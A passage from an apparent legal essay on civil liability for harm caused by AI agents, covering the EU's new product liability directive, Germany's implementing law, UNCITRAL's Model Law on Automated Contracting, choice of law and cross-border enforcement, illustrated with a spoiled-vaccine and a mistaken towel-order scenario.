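If a product is defective and the harm is the kind such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link too. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The withdrawn proposal had similar mechanisms, but here liability is strict, so the victim never has to prove that anyone was careless.

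The defendant is usually the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or certain other firms in the supply chain, sometimes including an online platform. An operator can also be liable as a manufacturer if it develops an AI agent for its own use or substantially modifies somebody else's. Choosing settings and permissions that the developer provided for would probably not be a substantial modification, but extensive retraining might be.

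Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover pure financial loss, discrimination or damage to reputation. The publishers who sued Google in Munich, the airline passenger in Canada and the rejected applicants in the Workday case could therefore not have used it. The same limits exclude much of the harm AI agents can do in offices, such as sending money to the wrong account.

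### Germany's implementing law

Germany needed most of 2026 to pass the necessary law. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), is dated 25 February and describes the reform as the first comprehensive one since 1989. In its presentation *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the medical technology industry's association BVMed still expected parliament to finish by the end of May, but the vote took place in October. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules apply in Germany from 9 December.

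The larger change for German litigation is disclosure, which gives claimants something close to a right to search an opponent's documents, though only for product liability claims. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, objected, telling the Bundestag that the bill went further on evidence than the directive required and would cause disproportionate bureaucracy. The reform also removes the cap on a producer's total liability for injuries and the rule that victims bear the first 500 euros of property damage.

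The old law still applies to products marketed before the new directive applies, so an AI agent sold in November 2026 starts out under the old rules. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, software counts as newly marketed on the date of an update that substantially modifies it. Developers replace the models behind their AI agents so often that many older products may soon come under the new law, but parties to lawsuits will argue about which updates were substantial.

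Austria will miss the 9 December deadline for adopting the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria legislates, a victim there cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, because directives bind only states. Courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Victims in two neighbouring countries will therefore not have the same rights on 9 December, even though their governments have agreed on a common rule.

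### Why the pharmacy cannot use it

Even if the cooling plant's AI agent was defective and reached the market after 8 December 2026, the pharmacy would have no claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out a pharmacy owned by a company. This obstacle may not arise in Germany, where only pharmacists may own pharmacies and many own theirs personally. But the directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a pharmacy's stock of vaccines.

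If the same heat had ruined insulin that a tenant kept at home, the tenant could claim from the developer. The tenant could rely on the disclosure rules and the presumptions, and the operator's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed. A freelance photographer whose only laptop overheated could also claim if it held family pictures, because property used for both work and private purposes is covered.

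The exclusion continues the 1985 policy of protecting consumers and leaving businesses to rely on their contracts and insurance. That makes sense for a company that buys the faulty product, because it can negotiate with the seller. It makes less sense for the pharmacy, which had no dealings with the developer or the operator and so could not negotiate with either.

The pharmacy can still sue the developer under German fault law, which the directive does not displace. The farmer in the fowl pest case of 1968 won on that basis, although his hens were also business property. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive did not prevent France from going further and making producers strictly liable for damage to professional property. In that case, an overheated alternator had set fire to a hospital's generator in Lyon. The court's reasoning probably also applies to the new directive,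 but Germany's reform keeps to the narrower scope.

### Operators remain under national law

A claim against the operator depends on each member state's law, and the results vary widely even without special rules for AI. According to the 2019 report, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia generally presume fault, so the operator there would have to prove due care. French law makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable for the harm it causes, and the pharmacy could argue that the operator was the keeper of the cooling plant, whether or not a court treated the software as a thing.

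The new directive also makes developers easier to sue than operators. The tenant with the spoiled insulin can obtain evidence from the developer and rely on presumptions against it. A German tenant can use only ordinary procedure and the rule for neighbours against the operator, which set the permissions and skipped the nightly check. Claimants will therefore tend to sue the developer even where the operator could have prevented the accident more easily. A developer that has paid may seek a contribution from the operator, but it would have to prove the operator's fault.

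Operators could still face a common rule. Germany's governing parties have agreed to review AI liability at the European level. Andrea Bertolini, a critic of the experts' report, proposed in a 2025 study for the Parliament that a single operator be strictly liable for each high-risk system. The victim would know whom to sue, and that operator could then recover from others in the chain. As with the 2020 resolution, the rule's reach would depend largely on which systems were listed as high-risk, and a system that cools an ordinary commercial building would probably not be listed.

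## Worldwide rules: contracts, choice of law and foreign judgments

The European Union's common rules apply only within the EU, and no treaty settles who must compensate a stranger harmed by an AI agent. The only worldwide text that deals directly with the acts of automated systems is about contracts. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted this text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, by consensus in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote that December, recommends it to all states. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

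### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without requiring a person to review or intervene, so it applies to ordinary web shops as well as AI agents. A contract made through such a system is not invalid merely because no person checked it.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed how to attribute what their systems do, for instance by accepting a trading platform's rules, that agreement applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide for legislators published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists circumstances that can identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These circumstances matter most where a platform runs the software and its customers merely switch it on.

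Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional, and the parties can agree otherwise. Under article 10, nobody can excuse a breach of the law merely because an automated system was involved, which is similar to California's ban on the autonomy defence.

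UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September lists no enactment of the Model Law, but it has no column for the text yet, so an early adopter could be missing. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the commission adopted the new one. The Commonwealth may speed up enactment. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth launches model law to unlock growth in digital trade* (2025) announced a ready-made statute, which Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes as a way to help members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts.

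### An order for 1,000 instead of 100

Suppose a hotel's AI purchasing agent orders 1,000 towels at 8 euros each when the hotel needed 100. The supplier's software accepts within a second. The hotel now seems to owe 8,000 euros instead of 800.

Under article 7, the order counts as the hotel's because the hotel used the AI agent for buying. This is so even though nobody approved the order or can explain it.

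If the law governing the hotel's contract includes article 8, the supplier's knowledge matters. A supplier that has received an order for about 100 towels every month for three years should probably have noticed a tenfold jump, and cannot hold the hotel to the order for 1,000. It probably cannot argue that software took the order and no employee looked, since the test includes what it ought to have known. If this was the hotel's first order, the supplier had no reason to suspect an error and can demand the full price. The hotel also loses if it could have expected the error, for example because the AI agent had already confused single towels with packs of ten.

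Without article 8, the national law of mistake applies, and it varies by country. In 2005 the German Federal Court of Justice let an online shop withdraw from the sale of a laptop because software had changed the intended price of 2,650 euros to 245. Singapore's highest court was stricter in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency platform, trading programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to do so. The judges considered whether the programmer who wrote the winning program knew of a mistake, and found no such knowledge. Under that approach, the supplier of the towels might win even if it should have noticed the error.

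The parties can avoid the dispute by agreeing terms in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, partly because they expect legislation to take time. They wrote the draft for the European Law Institute (ELI), an association of scholars, judges and practising lawyers, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. ELI had not approved it as of May 2026.

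Their options divide the risk differently. One frees the hotel from any outcome that the contract defines as unexpected. Another does so only if the hotel gives prompt notice, so a hotel that does nothing when the towels arrive has to pay for them. A third lets the hotel object but leaves the decision to both parties, which in effect gives the supplier a veto. The fourth lets the hotel choose whether to accept the unexpected order, which seems generous because the hotel could keep the towels if prices had risen and reject them if prices had fallen. If the contract defines "unexpected" by limits that the user set in its own software, the supplier may bear the risk of a limit it never saw.

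### Why states could agree on contracts

Attribution nearly decides a dispute over an order, because a buyer must pay for what it has validly ordered. It does not decide who pays for the spoiled vaccines, a question the five legal systems answer differently. The Model Law's drafters considered a principle on liability in 2023, but the final text expressly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law.

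The narrow question they did answer was not very controversial. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without will or legal personality, and the Hangzhou judges likewise held that AI cannot be a company's legal agent. Businesses also both buy and sell, so a state has little reason to favour buyers or sellers, whereas operators and the strangers they harm are more clearly separate groups. And businesses that dislike the Model Law's rule on attribution can agree on their own, which the operator and the pharmacy had no opportunity to do.

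Even so, the agreement was limited. Article 8 is optional because the drafters feared that a compulsory rule would interfere with national contract law. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a more ambitious measure, a complete optional sales law for cross-border trade, but later withdrew it for lack of support.

### A Korean operator and a German pharmacy

Without common rules on liability, the outcome of a cross-border claim depends on which court hears it, which country's law that court applies and whether the judgment can be enforced where the defendant keeps its money. Suppose the operator is a Korean company that leases the German building and controls its cooling plant from Seoul over the internet. It has no office, staff or money in Germany.

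The pharmacy can sue in Germany, where the damage occurred. EU jurisdiction rules mostly protect defendants based in the EU and leave claims against others to national law. German law lets a victim sue where the harmful act took place or where it had its effect. The pharmacy can also sue in Korea, because the company has its seat there.

A German court would apply German law. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs a tort claim, even if that country is outside the EU. Under article 4, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the cause lies elsewhere. If both parties habitually reside in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court can also depart from these rules if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. Korean safety rules could still matter as evidence of how the operator was expected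 to behave in Seoul.

Other courts would start from their own rules, as the table shows for a wrong setting made in Seoul that spoils vaccines in Germany.

| Court | Rule for choosing the law | Law applied to the vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Rome II: the place where the damage occurs | German |
| England | Rome II, which Britain kept after leaving the EU | German |
| United States | Varies; many states look for the most significant relationship to the accident | Probably German |
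| China | Article 44 of the 2010 statute on foreign-related cases: the place of the tort, which can mean the conduct or the harm | German or Korean |
| Korea | Article 52 of the Private International Law Act: the place of the conduct or of the harm | German or Korean |

Chinese and Korean law, like Rome II, make an exception where both parties live in the same country. Korean courts have also let victims choose the more favourable law when the conduct and the harm occurred in different countries. For the pharmacy, the better choice depends on who made the mistake. If it was an employee, Korean law is better because Korean courts hardly ever accept an employer's proof of due care. If it was an AI agent, German law is better because its rule for neighbours probably makes the operator prove that it took precautions. The chosen law governs the burden of proof as well as liability for helpers,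 so a Korean judge who applies German law should also apply the German burden of proof.

Under the same principle, if a German operator's careless employee spoiled a pharmacy's stock in Korea, a German court would apply Korean law, and the records that might protect the employer under German law would be of little use.

Article 4 works well when goods spoil in a known place, but it is harder to apply when an AI agent sends money to the wrong account, because lawyers can argue about where a purely financial loss occurs. Rome II also excludes defamation and privacy claims, so each EU country uses its own rules for many false statements by chatbots.

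### Enforcing the judgment

If the pharmacy wins in Germany, it must still collect the operator's money in Korea. A Korean court will enforce a final foreign judgment under four conditions: the foreign court had jurisdiction by Korean standards, the defendant received the claim in time to defend itself, the result does not offend Korean public policy, and the foreign country treats Korean judgments comparably. The pharmacy can probably satisfy them, because the operator must have foreseen that a plant in Germany could cause damage there and because German law sets similar conditions. But enforcement requires a second court case. If the pharmacy sued in Seoul instead, it could enforce the judgment at once, but it would have to sue in a foreign language, far from the evidence in the building.

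The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention should make it easier to enforce civil judgments abroad, since its member states agree to enforce each other's. As of mid-2025, it bound the EU and the United Kingdom. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and China and Korea had neither signed nor ratified it.

Joining would not necessarily help the pharmacy. For injury and damage to tangible property, the convention covers a judgment only if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court decided the case, regardless of where the harm occurred. The operator would argue that the act or omission took place in Seoul, where it configured the AI agent and neglected the nightly check. The pharmacy would reply that the act was the change of setting, which happened at the plant in Germany. The drafters finished the text before this kind of AI agent existed,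 and a court could reasonably accept either argument. If the software ran on a server in a third country, someone would probably argue that the act took place there.

Claims for purely financial loss do not meet that test, and the convention excludes defamation and privacy. Some victims can use other grounds, for example if the defendant was based in the country of the judgment or accepted the court's jurisdiction. A country may also enforce more judgments than the convention requires, as Korea does under its own law. But outside the convention, English judges generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its court. A German pharmacy with a claim against an operator in London might therefore do better to sue in London, where the judge would apply German law anyway.

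Inside the EU, by contrast, a German judgment against a French operator can be enforced in France without a separate approval procedure. EU governments accepted this while keeping their own tort law, which suggests that enforcement is easier to agree on than liability.

### European model rules on helpers

Scholars have twice drafted a common European tort law, including rules on liability for helpers. The European Group on Tort Law published the Principles of European Tort Law in 2005. Under article 6:102, a principal is liable for damage that its "auxiliaries" cause within the scope of their functions by falling below the required standard of conduct. Independent contractors do not count as auxiliaries. The group rejected the rule in section 831 of the German code, which lets a principal escape liability by proving due care.

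The Draft Common Frame of Reference, which a larger network of scholars completed in 2009, is a model civil code covering contracts, torts and other subjects. It has a similar rule on helpers, under which anyone who employs or "similarly engages" another person is liable for damage that person causes intentionally or negligently in the course of the work.

Both rules presuppose a person who can be careless, so neither covers an AI agent directly. Article 4:202 of the 2005 Principles does fit. It makes a business that uses auxiliaries *or technical equipment* liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output, unless the business proves that it met the required standard of conduct. A defect is any deviation from what people can reasonably expect of the enterprise. In the test case, the operator would be liable for the employee's mistake but not for the maintenance firm's. It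 would also be liable for the AI agent's mistake unless it proved that weekly checks were adequate. The article thus solves part of the AI problem, almost by accident, because liability depends on whether the business worked properly and not on which part of it failed.

No legislature has enacted either text. They show that experts from strict and fault-based traditions could agree on employers' liability when no government had to make concessions.

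### Current projects

Work on AI agents by the main international and professional bodies still concentrates on contracts and products. Besides the contract terms, the European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules in 2025 for consumers who use digital assistants to make contracts. Its *ELI Webinar on Product Liability and Digital Harms* (2026) presented a supplement on whether providers of AI chatbots may be liable under the EU's new product rules. The supplement concerns producers, not operators.

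The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* aims to set out principles for assigning responsibility for harm caused by AI, based on existing common-law tort doctrines. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024, and its advisers were due to discuss a draft in June 2026. Because the project starts from existing doctrine, it is more likely to refine negligence and product liability than to treat AI agents like employees. Its principles will not bind courts, but state judges may follow them, as they follow the Restatements.

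UNCITRAL's current work concerns digital commerce rather than accidents, so it would not settle whom the pharmacy could sue. UNCITRAL (2026) has drafted a consolidated text that would combine the Model Law with its older texts on electronic commerce, after finding that states had adopted those texts unevenly. According to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from the Russian research centre ICLRC, the commission's July session instructed the secretariat to cooperate with ELI on the contract terms. It also planned a joint session in November with the Hague Conference, the organisation behind the Judgments Convention, on digital platforms, payments and digital assets.

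### For and against common rules on liability

A firm that runs cooling plants in thirty countries has to know the liability law of each, and so does its insurer. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, favours one strict regime for high-risk systems in the EU, partly to avoid this fragmentation. A single regime would also let victims judge their prospects without first paying a lawyer to work out which law applies.

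A second argument for common liability rules is that countries will otherwise compete for AI firms by weakening liability. Article 4 of Rome II makes that less likely for physical harm, because an operator cannot change which law applies by moving its headquarters. If Korea relaxed its rules, German courts would still apply German law to damage in Germany. The change would mainly disadvantage people harmed in Korea, including those harmed by foreign firms. The greater danger is that an operator will keep its assets in a country where victims' judgments are hard to enforce. Common liability rules would not solve that problem, but a better judgments convention with more members would.

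Having different rules in different places is useful while nobody knows which rule works best. Economists could study how workers' compensation affected accidents only because American states introduced it at different times. A uniform rule is also slow to correct. The EU agreed on product liability rules in 1985 but did not explicitly include software until 2024.

Countries also differ in how they care for injured people. New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public scheme since 1974 and bars most lawsuits over injuries, so a strict rule for AI operators would serve little purpose there unless it also funded the scheme. In the United States, a victim without good health insurance may need damages to pay the hospital. These differences matter much less for the pharmacy, because no welfare system replaces spoiled stock.

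States have nevertheless sometimes agreed on liability to strangers. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments negotiated a treaty on oil pollution. In its present form, the treaty makes the tanker's registered owner liable without fault, up to a limit and with few exceptions. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must insure against this liability, and member states must enforce each other's judgments. Germany, Britain, China and Korea have joined, while the United States has its own statute. A similar treaty for AI agents would probably be harder to agree on. Tankers have registered owners and an oil spill is a narrow, recognisable kind of accident, whereas AI agents do many kinds of work and often nobody outside the firm knows whose they are.

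### Where agreement looks most feasible

Identifying the operator is therefore a sensible place to start. International law already requires aircraft on international flights to carry nationality and registration marks. A similar rule could require the operator of an AI agent to attach its own name and address to whatever the agent sends or changes outside the firm. States with strict liability and states with fault liability would both find this useful, and neither would have to adopt the other's rule.

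Judges in all five countries can already draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence it should have produced, although the conditions differ. These powers would be more useful if a common rule also required operators to record an AI agent's actions and keep the records for a fixed period. Each country could decide whether an operator without a log is presumed to be at fault or is liable outright.

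Disclosure is harder. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed making parties disclose information such as the operator's identity and operation logs, but only referred to whatever national law requires, because they did not want separate rules for contracts made by software and contracts made by people. That reason does not apply to accidents, but trade secrets and different traditions of civil procedure are still obstacles. All five countries have joined the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which lets a court ask a foreign court to obtain evidence. A German judge can already use it to request the cooling plant's logs from Seoul. States could take a modest step beyond the Convention by agreeing on what an AI agent's log must contain, so that the judge would know what to ask for.
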